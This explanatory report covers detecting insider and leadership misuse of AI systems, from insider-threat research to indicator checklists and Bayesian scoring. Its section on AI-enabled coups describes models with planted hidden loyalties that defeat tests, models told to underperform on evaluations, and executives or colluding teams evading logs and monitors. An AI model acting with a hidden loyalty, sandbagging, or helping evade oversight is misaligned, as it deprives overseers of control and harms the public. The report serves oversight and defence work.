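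In *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*, Allen, Parsons and colleagues are more favourable towards insider-threat models in general. They consider them better supported by data than models of threat assessment, the practice of judging whether someone may become violent. But a model can be better supported than those and still predict poorly which employee will misuse a system. No study since 2022 appears to have tested whether a high critical-path score predicts later misuse. An independent test would be especially valuable because the developers' company earns money from training people to use the model.

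### What large collections of cases found

Researchers have also gathered cases without starting from the critical path. The most detailed public collection is in *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which used public sources to study 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Department of Defense. The study had no comparison group of innocent employees, so its figures show how common a sign was among offenders but not whether it was rarer among everyone else.

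The offenders were male but otherwise had no common demographic profile, and their ages ranged from 15 to 66. Their sex may reveal little, since more than half were serving in the armed forces, which are mostly male. Only nine had sought a job in order to take material, so most would have had nothing to hide at a job interview.

All 83 people had done something that matched the US government's grounds for refusing a security clearance. This is of limited use as a warning, because the category that matched all of them was mishandling protected information, which is more or less the crime itself. Jaros and colleagues concluded that by the time someone shows such a sign, it is probably too late to intervene.

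The researchers got more useful results from ten signs used in threat assessment, such as planning, a recent loss or a setback at work. At least one applied to 65 of the 83 offenders. For 20 offenders, a setback at work, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to their decision to offend. Money was the most common motive, which the researchers attributed to greed rather than debt. Few offenders showed signs of financial trouble, so a company that watched for employees in debt would have missed most of them.

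Two studies found very different rates of alcohol problems among offenders. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted US spies in which 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Jaros and colleagues found behaviour matching the government's alcohol criteria in only 12 of their 83 cases. The groups of offenders differed, but public sources may also omit drinking problems that an interview or a personnel file would reveal.

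Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published a study of insider cases in 2013. *Reducing Insider Risk*, a CPNI publication, says that CPNI staff analysed cases from the UK and overseas to understand why they happened and what could have prevented them. The textbook *Mastering Risk Management* reports that unauthorised disclosure was the most frequent act and financial gain the main motive, each at 47%. The vast majority of the insiders were men. These figures again cover only offenders. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), a leaflet from the agency that replaced CPNI, notes that some employees in the study had no malicious intent when they joined but that their loyalties later changed.

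Whitty (2018), in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, studied 99 insider attacks in the UK, partly by interviewing managers and coworkers who had known the insider. Such interviews can recover details that never reached a court, but everyone she interviewed already knew about the attack, and hindsight may have shaped their accounts. She found several routes to an attack, and her types of insider include the disgruntled employee, the show-off, the addict and the career criminal. A checklist based only on a resentful loner could miss the other types.

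### Who notices, and who reports it

The table sorts the usual signs by who is likely to observe them.

| Observer | Usual signs | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Talk of revenge or of being owed something, hints about a plan, unusual interest in another team's work | Letting off steam, curiosity |
| Managers | Missed meetings, falling performance, arguments, anger at a review | Illness, trouble at home, an unfair review |
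| Personnel staff | Earlier dismissals or convictions, a demotion, a formal grievance, undeclared outside work | An old mistake, a justified complaint, a misunderstood rule |
| Software that reads messages | More anger, blame or talk of being a victim than in peers' messages | Real mistreatment, sarcasm, a job that involves criticism |

Colleagues may be the best placed of these observers, because offenders sometimes confide in them. In the US defence cases, 21 of the 83 offenders told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing. Most of these people were friends or colleagues. A study of attacks on financial firms' systems, cited by Shaw and Sellers, found that other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. In a US study of insider fraud summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, the fraud was most often discovered through audits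 and whistle-blowing by staff. Fraud-detection software was known to have played a part in only 6% of cases.

People who notice warning signs don't always report them. Jaros and colleagues found that someone had noticed concerning behaviour, or a change in behaviour, in 32 of their 83 cases, and that someone had reported it in 23 of those 32. The true reporting rate is probably lower than this 72%, because a report is likely to surface in court papers or news stories, whereas a colleague who noticed something and kept quiet has little reason to admit it afterwards.

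Shaw and Sellers give three reasons why coworkers don't report concerns: they worry about ruining someone's career, fear retribution, or believe that management favours the person. NPSA recommends a confidential reporting system, which could reduce the fear of retribution. It would work less well on a team of six, where the person reported could easily guess who made the report. At AI companies, staff may also fear that managers would use a report against an internal critic, particularly after OpenAI dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks.

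Managers are often the first to notice unusual behaviour, according to NPSA, and can intervene before a problem becomes serious. But a manager may also have caused an employee's grievance. If Maya's manager alone decided whether to report her, he would be judging a complaint that was partly about him.

### Software that reads messages for mood

Some companies have tried to rely less on colleagues by scanning employees' messages for signs of resentment. Shaw describes a program called Cognition that looks for anger, blame and a sense of victimhood, and flags people whose levels differ significantly from their peers'. He reports that this combination has distinguished employees who were merely unhappy from those who had shown other signs of insider risk. That is a weaker result than identifying misusers, since many people who show signs of risk never misuse anything. The tool is also based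 on Shaw's own research, and no independent test of it appears to be public.

Even an accurate program would miss people who aren't resentful or who keep their feelings out of writing. The critical-path developers accept that only some insiders grow more disgruntled. Revenge was a motive for just 13 of the 83 US defence offenders, though people can be resentful without wanting revenge.

Besides resentment, the Cognition software assesses substance abuse, religious extremism, suicide risk and personality, according to Shaw. Employees who know this may stop writing candidly to colleagues. The company would then lose the evidence the program relies on, along with some of the ordinary conversation in which people notice that a friend is struggling.

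### Nationality and foreign ties

In June 2026, AI companies faced the urgent question of whether foreign nationality should count as a warning sign. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but only for those two models. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

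One argument for considering foreign ties is that another government may be able to pressure or reward someone through relatives, money or loyalty. US clearance rules treat some foreign contacts as a risk for this reason, and 63 of the 83 US defence offenders took material for a foreign person, organisation or government. Nationality may also matter legally. Homeland Security News Wire points out that testing a model's knowledge of weapons or hacking could release export-controlled information to whoever runs the test. If that person is a foreign national, the company may have a compliance problem even if nobody intends any harm.

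The figures give little support to treating foreign-born staff as suspects. Among the 57 US defence offenders whose citizenship history Jaros and colleagues could establish, 40 were born US citizens and 17 were naturalised. To tell whether naturalised citizens were overrepresented, one would need to know their share of the people with similar access. The figures are also very little help in assessing foreign nationals at private companies, who seldom hold the kind of defence job in the study.

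Nationality would be a crude warning sign even if it had some connection with misuse. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, 400 of them foreign nationals, and one person is misusing a model. Even if the company knew that this person was a foreign national, suspecting the whole group would wrong 399 people and give them a grievance. Shaw warns that managers can increase the risk by overreacting to social ties that pose no threat.

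Homeland Security News Wire argues for a published, risk-based framework for vetting foreign employees who have sensitive access. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter to Anthropic had already directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence agencies to work with AI companies, and it listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of assistance. Such vetting can check what a person has access to and whether they have hidden obligations to a foreign government or company. The same checks make sense for citizens. A rule requiring staff to declare outside jobs would have covered Ding's role at a Chinese start-up regardless of his nationality.

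Risk-based vetting is fairer than a blanket ban and wastes less talent, but it isn't a reliable filter. At least 53 of the 83 US defence offenders held a security clearance when they began taking material, so they had already passed government vetting. Most people in these collections of cases changed after they were hired, so a check at hiring needs follow-up whenever someone's access or circumstances change.

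### Signs that transfer poorly to AI companies

Several traditional warning signs are ordinary at an AI company. Researchers often work odd hours and change employers, and a former colleague at a rival company may be a co-author or a close friend. Shaw and Sellers would allow an analyst to count any earlier contact with a group that poses a risk to the organisation, even if the person's job explains the contact. If an AI company counted competitors and foreign laboratories as such groups, it could flag a large part of its research staff. Sudden wealth is also an unreliable sign where employees can sell shares in a fast-growing company.

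Open disagreement about safety is the hardest sign to handle. In 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that they feared unreleased models were not safe enough, and some employees' whole job is to find faults in models before release. Software that judges mood from employees' writing might well flag a safety researcher who writes that executives are ignoring a danger and will be to blame for the result. If the company then investigated her, her colleagues would learn not to raise such warnings.

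Disagreement can still be relevant. Ideology was the second most common motive among the US defence offenders, recorded for 25 of the 83, and an engineer who believes a model is dangerous might secretly alter it to delay its release. Such an engineer differs from an honest critic in conduct. Arguing in a meeting that the company should not release a model is part of the job. But if the same engineer then asks for permission to edit the model's training data, which his work doesn't require, a reviewer has good reason to ask why.

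## Signs that a group or the leadership is misusing a system

Checklists aimed at single employees rely on a misuser looking unusual and on someone independent investigating. A group can arrange for none of its members to look unusual, and leaders can prevent an independent investigation. For example, an engineer who asks for permission to edit training data has to justify the request to a reviewer, but that check fails if the reviewer is helping him or if the request comes from the executive who decides whether the reviewer keeps her job.

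In the earlier example, one researcher stood out by sending a model 80 more requests in a week than her peers' average. If five colleagues had shared those 80 requests, each would have sent only 16 more than usual, which is less than one standard deviation. A reviewer could catch them only by looking at the team as a whole. The reviewer might notice that total use had risen without a new project, or that five people were asking about different parts of the same bank's software.

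Members of a group can also cover for each other. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, imagined the team that shapes a model's character planting a hidden loyalty and the team that tests for hidden goals letting it pass. The trainers might not need the testers' help if they could read the testers' code, because they could then train the model to pass the tests. Davidson therefore wants companies to keep the two teams' work separate.

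Leaders need fewer accomplices to misuse a system. If a chief executive gives himself access to a helpful-only model, the log shows an approved request. He can also define his own task, so comparing what he does with what his job requires won't reveal misuse. The security staff who read the logs usually work for him, and he may be able to exempt his account from logging altogether. Managers often report behavioural signs to the company, but a chief executive answers only to a board whose members may rarely see him at work.

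### How AI could help a few people seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take over a country. The report assumes AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and strategy, well beyond the systems of April 2025. It identifies three risk factors.

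One sign is an AI system that is loyal to an institution's leaders. Today, a leader who wants to do something illegal needs soldiers, officials or engineers to go along with it, and some may refuse. AI systems trained to obey one person would not refuse. The training may not look sinister at the time. In one scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out harmful orders as long as they are legal, which might include planting a hidden loyalty in its successor.

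A system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve everyone while working for one person. Executives at a leading AI company are probably best placed to create one, especially once AI does most of the research and few people see how the company trains its models. A chief executive could order obedient internal systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. One of these models might eventually help build military equipment, and even careful tests by the military could miss the hidden loyalty because the models would have put great effort into passing them.

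Exclusive access to powerful abilities is the remaining risk factor. The paper predicts that companies will restrict dangerous abilities even among their own staff, while chief executives will demand unmonitored access for reasons such as productivity or legal liability. Leaders can also direct computing power to their own projects, and they might hide how capable a model is by telling it to do badly on tests. These risk factors reinforce each other, since someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could plant a loyalty that nobody else has the tools to find.

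### Objections to the scenario

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that arms manufacturers have weapons but don't stage coups. Davidson replied that manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons, and that several rival firms would have to conspire. He expects autonomous weapons to remove the need for soldiers, and thinks only one to three companies may end up with the most powerful AI. If either forecast is wrong, the history of arms manufacturers remains reassuring.

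Filan also argued that a company able to build a secretly loyal model should worry that the model was secretly disloyal to the company. Davidson thought the company could keep its best tests out of training, so that a model taught to fool outsiders wouldn't learn to fool its makers. But he conceded that plotters would probably have to push their AI into the military faster than rivals did, and that executives who feared losing control of the AI would hesitate to do so.

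Davidson has doubts about whether a company could carry out a coup. If the company kept a model's weights, someone with a better test might, five years later, discover a loyalty planted in the model. Military equipment will probably run on hundreds of specialised AI systems, and making all of them loyal to one company may be too difficult. A head of state has an easier route, because he can openly demand that military AI obey him as commander-in-chief and claim that the law supports him.

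Leaders might also remove the safeguards in their way. Forethought accepts that they could remove many of them, but argues that removing some would require another party's consent, as with the terms of a contract between a company and a government. Forethought also thinks that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, but no data support that assumption about their character. Still, a leader who dismantles a cheap, well-established safeguard will probably have to do so in front of the people who run it.

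Lesser forms of leadership misuse don't depend on any of these forecasts. For example, four executives could hide a model from their board and trade on its advice without having an army of robots, and they could leave many of the same signs.

### Observable signs

The report on coups contains no checklist, so the signs in the table come from its risk factors. Signs marked "described" are conduct that the report, or Davidson in the interview, mentions as something leaders or plotters might do. Signs marked "inferred" follow from an argument or recommended safeguard in either source.

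| Risk factor | Sign | Basis | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to leaders | Managers drop ethical limits from an internal AI system's instructions | Described | The limits blocked legitimate work |
| Loyalty to leaders | AI systems replace the staff who review sensitive requests | Inferred | The company is automating many jobs |
| Hidden loyalty | Someone adds a training stage that the records omit | Described | Poor note-keeping during an experiment |
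| Hidden loyalty | Auditors cannot see training data or code | Inferred | The company is protecting trade secrets |
| Hidden loyalty | The company deletes or locks away an old model and its records | Described | Storage costs, or fear of theft |
| Exclusive access | The list of people with access shrinks as a model improves | Described | Good security |
| Exclusive access | An executive's use of a model goes unlogged | Described | Confidential legal advice |
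| Exclusive access | A project that nobody will name uses a large share of computing power | Inferred | A secret product, or poor accounting |
| Exclusive access | The board hears of weaker results than the model's users see | Inferred | Tests often miss what users notice |
| Any | Oversight staff lose their place on a project | Inferred | A reorganisation, or poor work |

The shrinking access list is probably the weakest of these signs, because good security also requires limiting access. If a company let every employee use a dangerous model, outsiders could steal it more easily and a lone employee would have more chances to misuse it. A short list reduces both risks, but it also suits leaders who want the model for themselves.

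An exemption from logging is harder to explain than restricted access, because a company can keep a model away from most of its staff and still record what the remaining few do with it. Forethought recommends doing both for models without refusals, and suggests requiring several people to consent to access as another option. If an executive needs to discuss a lawsuit with a model in private, an outside lawyer could hold the log.

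Chip usage can reveal a hidden project even when its users have evaded logging, because the project still needs chips to run. For example, suppose a company runs 100,000 chips and its named projects account for 91,000. If repairs and idle time normally explain 5,000 of the rest, someone should be able to say who is using the other 4,000. The comparison requires someone who can see how all the chips are used, and a leader could defeat it by listing the project under an ordinary-sounding name.

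Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it would change if anyone altered them. Staff can store copies in several safe places and regularly check the model against them. An unexplained change would suggest tampering, but the method cannot detect a loyalty that someone planted during training.

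Nobody appears to have tested any of these signs against real cases of leadership misuse. An auditor could use them to decide what to ask, but not to calculate how likely an executive is to be guilty.

### Claude Mythos Preview as an example

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how the same sign can be interpreted in opposite ways. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the partners with access included big technology companies and banks, and that Anthropic was adding another 150 organisations.

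On the favourable reading, Anthropic gave defenders time to fix their software before attackers had similar tools. That resembles Forethought's advice for preventing coups, which is to share hacking abilities first with those who protect critical systems and more widely later.

A suspicious observer would start with the fact that a private company chose, by its own criteria, who could use the model and who could defend themselves with it. Leaders who wanted such a model for themselves would also keep the list short and cite security as the reason. They might let in partners whose defensive work made the restriction look respectable.

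The public facts fit the favourable reading better. Anthropic was open about the restriction and lengthened the list, while leaders who wanted the model for themselves would be more likely to shorten it. But these facts don't show how Anthropic's own executives used Mythos Preview. To rule out the suspicious reading, someone independent of the executives would have to check whether the logs covered their accounts and who could read those logs.

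### Who could see the signs

Six companies promised more independent checking in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and their executives signed on 29 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee both sets of reports. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it.

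A board committee has the authority to question a chief executive, which few employees would dare to do. But the committee relies largely on what auditors tell it, and the accord directs auditors to examine how models behave, such as whether they hack into systems unexpectedly. An auditor could do that work thoroughly without asking which executives have unlogged access. The board could add that question to the auditor's instructions.

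The companies were still setting up these bodies in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for their internal controls in place and would aim to hold a board committee meeting.

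Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could see more than an auditor who visits occasionally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses risks that arise earlier, during internal deployment. Apollo also wants evaluators to examine a company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers every deployment. That check is meant to catch misbehaving AI, but it might also reveal that an executive's account is exempt from monitoring.

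Anthropic committed to such evaluators in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six people, with company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

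METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Excluding privileged material is reasonable, since a company needs to be able to talk to its lawyers, but it could also shelter an executive who routed his use of a model through the legal department. Forethought expects leaders to cite legal liability as one reason for demanding unmonitored access.

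OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment than Altman's promise.

Evaluators may also have reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, runs a joint business group with it, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Such ties matter more when evaluators are looking for misuse by leadership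 than when they are testing a model, because they might have to accuse the person who signed their contract.

Regulators can demand information that a company would rather keep private, but the existing rules mostly address other dangers. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use, such as help with weapons that could kill dozens of people. The law probably wouldn't cover executives who secretly traded on a model's advice.

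The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers risk assessment throughout a model's life and security against insiders. Its insider measures focus on people who might steal or tamper with the weights, so they offer less protection against a chief executive who misuses the model without stealing or altering it. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model kept for internal use.

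More audits are coming. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists safety audits in Illinois, a new California process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that includes independent evaluation.

Employees are often better placed than outsiders to notice that a colleague has lost access or that a project has no name. They may stay silent if they lack legal protection, and automation could leave fewer employees to notice. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Leaders who control a model's training might remove that feature, but its removal would be another warning sign to anyone who knew it had existed.

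### When the misuser works for a government

Government officials can misuse an AI system too, and the developer may have no records of it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the developer doesn't keep users' questions or the model's answers. Agencies have a good reason for this, since stored questions about military operations would attract spies. But the developer may then have little evidence of misuse except bills and contract negotiations. If an agency suddenly spent much more or asked the company to drop a rule on domestic surveillance, staff would have reason to ask why, though a lawful new programme could explain either.

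Officials may also get early access to models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts proposed 90 days. In a coalition letter that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish the confidential framework for this access. Unless the framework is published, outsiders cannot easily check which officials may use a model early or what records they must keep.

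An agency can catch some misuse by auditing its own logs, as the NSA did when it audited queries. But the auditors work for the same agency as the people they watch, which is a serious weakness if its leaders are the ones misusing the system. Human subordinates provide another check because they can refuse orders, as several South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. AI systems that replaced such officers might not refuse.

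Forethought therefore proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would send suspicious entries to a body such as a congressional committee or the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and whistleblowers in national security would be free to speak to Congress. An agency's leaders can't dismiss the people who would receive these signs, but those people also have to want to look into them. Congress has more incentive to look when the president's opponents control it, so the strength of this check may change with elections.

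## Building an indicator checklist

An indicator checklist is a fixed list of warning signs, with a rule for scoring each sign and a response for each level of concern. A company that has gathered dozens of possible signs of misuse can use one to decide in advance which signs staff should look for and what they should do when they find one. To build the checklist, a team specifies the misuse it wants to detect, lists the steps that misuse requires, identifies the visible traces each step would leave, and assigns someone to watch for them. The team then words the items so that two raters would score them alike, weights them, and sets the score that triggers each response.

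A hypothetical case illustrates the procedure. Victor, a billing analyst at an AI company, has permission to use an internal assistant that searches calendars, meeting notes and chat threads. An investor has offered him money for early news of a merger, so he asks the assistant which executives are meeting, with whom and about what. The merger has nothing to do with his job, but each question looks harmless on its own.

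### From the misuse to its traces

Naming the misuse precisely keeps the list short. "Suspicious use of the assistant" could cover almost anything, whereas "using the assistant to reconstruct meetings about a confidential project, for an unauthorised purpose" helps the team see which records matter. Ready-made categories may not fit. *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure* (Greitzer, Purl and colleagues, 2019) describes SOFIT, a large catalogue of factors linked to insider threats, and considers how its signs relate to sabotage, data theft, fraud, accidental harm and workplace violence. Victor's conduct is closest to data theft, but he may never copy a file, so a list built to catch people moving files could miss him.

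The team then lists what Victor has to do. He must learn that the project exists, find out who works on it, ask about their meetings and pass the answers to the investor. He might also ask the assistant to arrange everything into a timeline, but he could do that on paper at home. Checklist items are harder to evade when they are based on steps that a misuser can't skip.

| Step | Visible trace | Observer |
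|---|---|---|
| Learn that the project exists | A question containing a code name his team doesn't use | Security analyst who reads the assistant's log |
| Find out who works on it | A request for access to the project's folder | The folder's owner |
| Ask about their meetings | Questions about the calendars of people he doesn't work with, and the entries the assistant retrieved | Security analyst |
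| Pass on the answers | An email to a private address | Email monitoring software, or nobody if he phones |

Each trace needs a named observer, because listing a sign doesn't help if nobody is responsible for watching for it. Maloof and Stephens's ELICIT system missed a staged software theft for this reason.

The person who sees a trace may also lack the knowledge to interpret it. An analyst can see in the log what Victor asked, but only someone on the merger team knows whether he was helping with its budget. If project leads kept a current list of outside helpers, the analyst could check it without revealing to Victor's colleagues that he was under suspicion.

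SOFIT catalogues 271 factors about individuals and 49 about organisations, in a hierarchy six or seven levels deep, but a company has to work out for itself how to detect them. For example, one factor is excessive personal use of a work computer, which a company might detect by counting visits to websites unrelated to work. Greitzer and colleagues left such detectors out of SOFIT because they differ between organisations and would probably have made the catalogue about ten times larger.

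### Where the items come from

Working forward from Victor's plan is a form of scenario analysis. It can produce checklist items for a kind of misuse that nobody has yet caught, which matters for AI companies because they have so few public cases to learn from. However, the list is limited by what the team can imagine, and a scenario can't show how often innocent employees do the same things.

Past cases show which signs real offenders displayed, but rarely how common those signs are among innocent employees. Many also involve older technology, so a checklist based on spies who photocopied documents, for example, would not cover questions to an AI assistant.

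Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps, although experts' answers depend on how they are asked. *Tackling the Insider Threat* (Catrantzos, 2010) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions separately and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Catrantzos recruited 12 people from his professional network, each with at least 20 years' experience. They included former intelligence officers, fraud investigators, a clinical psychologist and managers of critical infrastructure. They completed three rounds by email between January and April 2009.

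The experts began with familiar signs of a disgruntled employee, such as unexplained anger, secrecy and talk of beating the system. When Catrantzos then asked them to think like an attacker, they realised that the defences they had just recommended would barely slow them down. They also realised that they would rather send in a disciplined infiltrator than recruit an angry employee who might be hard to control. An infiltrator would take care not to show the signs on their original list.

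Catrantzos reports a consensus but gives no statistic for it. His question also pushed the experts toward the attacker's view, and the study concerned attacks that could destroy an institution, such as terrorism against infrastructure. It therefore doesn't establish that infiltrators are an AI company's main problem. A company could still copy the exercise by asking a few engineers how they would do what Victor did without triggering any indicator on the draft checklist.

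SOFIT draws on past cases, research and official guidelines. To find out how worrying its signs were, Greitzer and colleagues recruited 13 experts from at least five organisations, starting with their own contacts. Twelve had at least 11 years' experience in insider threat or a related field. The experts rated 202 signs from 0 (no concern) to 100 (gravest concern). Seven of them then ranked 45 invented cases each, with two to five signs per case. Greitzer and colleagues give no figure for how closely the experts agreed.

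An earlier study, *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010), did measure agreement. Its psychosocial model estimates risk from 12 behaviours that a manager could observe, including disgruntlement, disregard for authority and absenteeism. Two personnel specialists helped to build the model. Ten other staff at the same US government laboratory, nine in personnel and one a line manager, then sorted 24 invented cases by how much each one worried them.

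The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.68. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, was 0.71. That is fairly high, but the raters worked for the same employer, and personnel managers had recommended them for the study. Colleagues can share a mistaken idea of what a dangerous employee looks like.

Greitzer and colleagues acknowledged that a stronger test would follow employees over time and compare the model's predictions with what happened. The later papers on the model, both by Greitzer, Kangas and colleagues, *Identifying At-Risk Employees* (2012) and *Psychosocial Modeling of Insider Threat Risk* (2013), again compared it with the judgement of personnel specialists and managers.

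### Wording an item

A vague item leaves too much to the rater's judgment. In the psychosocial model, disengagement meant keeping to oneself, being detached and withdrawn, tending not to interact with others, and avoiding meetings. When the ten raters ranked the 12 signs by importance, one put disengagement first and another put it last. They disagreed even more about an employee who was both disengaged and under stress. Two raters scored this case 1 and 2, and two others scored it 73 and 74, on a scale that ran from 1 to the mid-90s.

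Greitzer and colleagues attributed such differences to the raters' experience and to how they interpreted the definitions. The definition of disengagement also combines several behaviours. An engineer who skips meetings but eats lunch with his team every day fits half of it, so one rater might tick the box and another leave it blank.

In Victor's case, "shows unusual interest in other teams' meetings" would have the same problem. A better item would be "In the past seven days, asked the assistant about meetings of five or more people outside his team and his assigned projects." The instructions should add that looking for a free slot in someone's calendar doesn't count. They should also let raters answer "unknown", since logs may be incomplete and a gap is not evidence of innocence.

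Catrantzos's checklist, which scores an organisation's defences rather than its employees, shows how to tie an answer to something the rater can find out. For one item, the rater judges how hard it is for a new employee to pass probation, and answers "low" if nobody can remember the last time someone failed. For another, the rater asks recent recruits, instead of the department responsible, how carefully the organisation checks new employees' identities.

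Two raters can test an item's wording by scoring the same 50 logs separately. Many of the logs should be borderline, because raters will usually agree on obviously harmless ones even if the item is badly worded. The team should also check the arithmetic. Catrantzos gives his checklist a maximum score of 70, but its seven items are worth up to nine points each, so the highest possible score is 63.

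### Four ways to combine the items

Counting gives every item one point. It's easy to explain and needs no estimates, but an employee who arrives late scores the same as one who deletes an audit log. Greitzer and colleagues found that counting accounted for about a quarter of the variation in experts' judgements (R² = 0.26 in the SOFIT study and 0.25 in the psychosocial study).

A weighted sum gives serious signs more points. Adding up the experts' ratings of each sign raised the figure in the SOFIT study to 0.48. In the psychosocial study, fitting the weights to the raters' scores gave 0.59. Fitting a separate weight for every sign raised the SOFIT figure to 0.76, but the researchers estimated these many weights from only 315 rankings. Some of that fit may be due to chance, and the fit might be weaker if other experts ranked new cases.

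Weighting the SOFIT signs by category gave an R² of 0.54. Greitzer and colleagues found that unusual data transfers, unusual network activity and major security violations raised a case most in the experts' rankings, while personality traits and radical beliefs had almost no effect. The experts evidently worried more about people's actions than their traits or beliefs, although this doesn't show that actual misusers behave in these ways.

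Adding points can also overstate risk when signs overlap. Greitzer (2022) compared two invented cases from a set of 57. An employee who was self-centred, callous and manipulative scored 182 points. Another who was manipulative, worked unusual hours and had tried to use privileges he didn't have scored 180. But the experts ranked the first case 47th in seriousness and the second 14th. SOFIT groups the first employee's three traits under one heading, the "dark triad" of personality, so the sum may have counted much the same thing three times.

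A Bayesian network can allow for such overlaps because it stores how likely combinations of signs are, as well as each sign by itself. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since even the psychosocial model's 12 signs, each present or absent, can combine in 4,096 ways. The two personnel specialists who helped build the model judged 110 scenarios, and software estimated the rest.

The network matched those two specialists closely, with an R² of 0.92 on 61 cases. When the researchers retrained it on nine of the ten later raters and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rater, the R² was 0.60. A weighted sum did almost as well under the same test, so the network's extra complexity barely improved the match. When nobody knows whether a sign is present, however, the network can use how common the sign usually is, whereas a simple count treats "unknown" as "no".

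Other researchers have looked for better evidence than expert opinion. Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian network model for predicting insider threats*, based a network on published research and then updated it with a survey of ordinary people. Such a survey can show how traits and circumstances go together in the general population, but it will include few serious misusers, if any.

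Structured professional judgement replaces the formula with a trained assessor. The assessor considers every item on a fixed list, decides how much each matters in this case, and gives an overall judgement with reasons. The approach is common in assessing the risk of violence, where the HCR-20 is a well-known example. An assessor could see that Victor's questions all came on the day his manager asked him to prepare a merger budget, and discount them. A formula would miss this unless someone had written an item for it. But the work is slow, and two assessors may reach different conclusions.

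Greitzer's studies can't show whether structured judgement is better than a formula, because they scored each formula by how closely it matched experts' judgements. Experts would do well on that test even if they were poor at identifying insiders who misuse AI systems. A sensible compromise is to use a weighted sum to screen everyone's records and have a trained assessor judge the few cases it flags.

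### Bayes' rule and double counting

A score of 180 doesn't reveal how likely it is that someone is misusing a system. Bayes' rule does, if the numbers put into it are right. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio of each sign**

A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the sign is among misusers than among other employees. If 40% of misusers and 4% of other employees ask about the meetings of five or more outsiders in a week, the ratio is 10.

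Suppose the company has 2,500 employees and one of them is misusing the assistant. Before anyone looks at the records, the odds that it is Victor are 1 to 2,499. The checklist then finds three signs:

- He asked about the meetings of five or more people outside his role (ratio 10).
- The assistant retrieved calendar entries from several other teams for him (ratio 5).
- He asked for access to a project folder that his work doesn't require (ratio 4).

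Multiplying the ratios gives 10 × 5 × 4 = 200, so the odds become 200 to 2,499. The probability that Victor is misusing the assistant is therefore 200 / (200 + 2,499), or about 7%. Although each of the three signs looks damning, he is still about 93% likely to be innocent because so few employees were misusing the assistant.

Even 7% is too high, because the assistant retrieved those calendar entries in response to Victor's questions. Anyone who asked the same questions, for good or bad reasons, would have gotten the same entries, so the retrieval record adds no new evidence, and including it counts the same act twice. Without it, the ratios multiply to 40 and the probability falls to 40 / 2,539, or about 1.6%, less than a quarter of the earlier figure.

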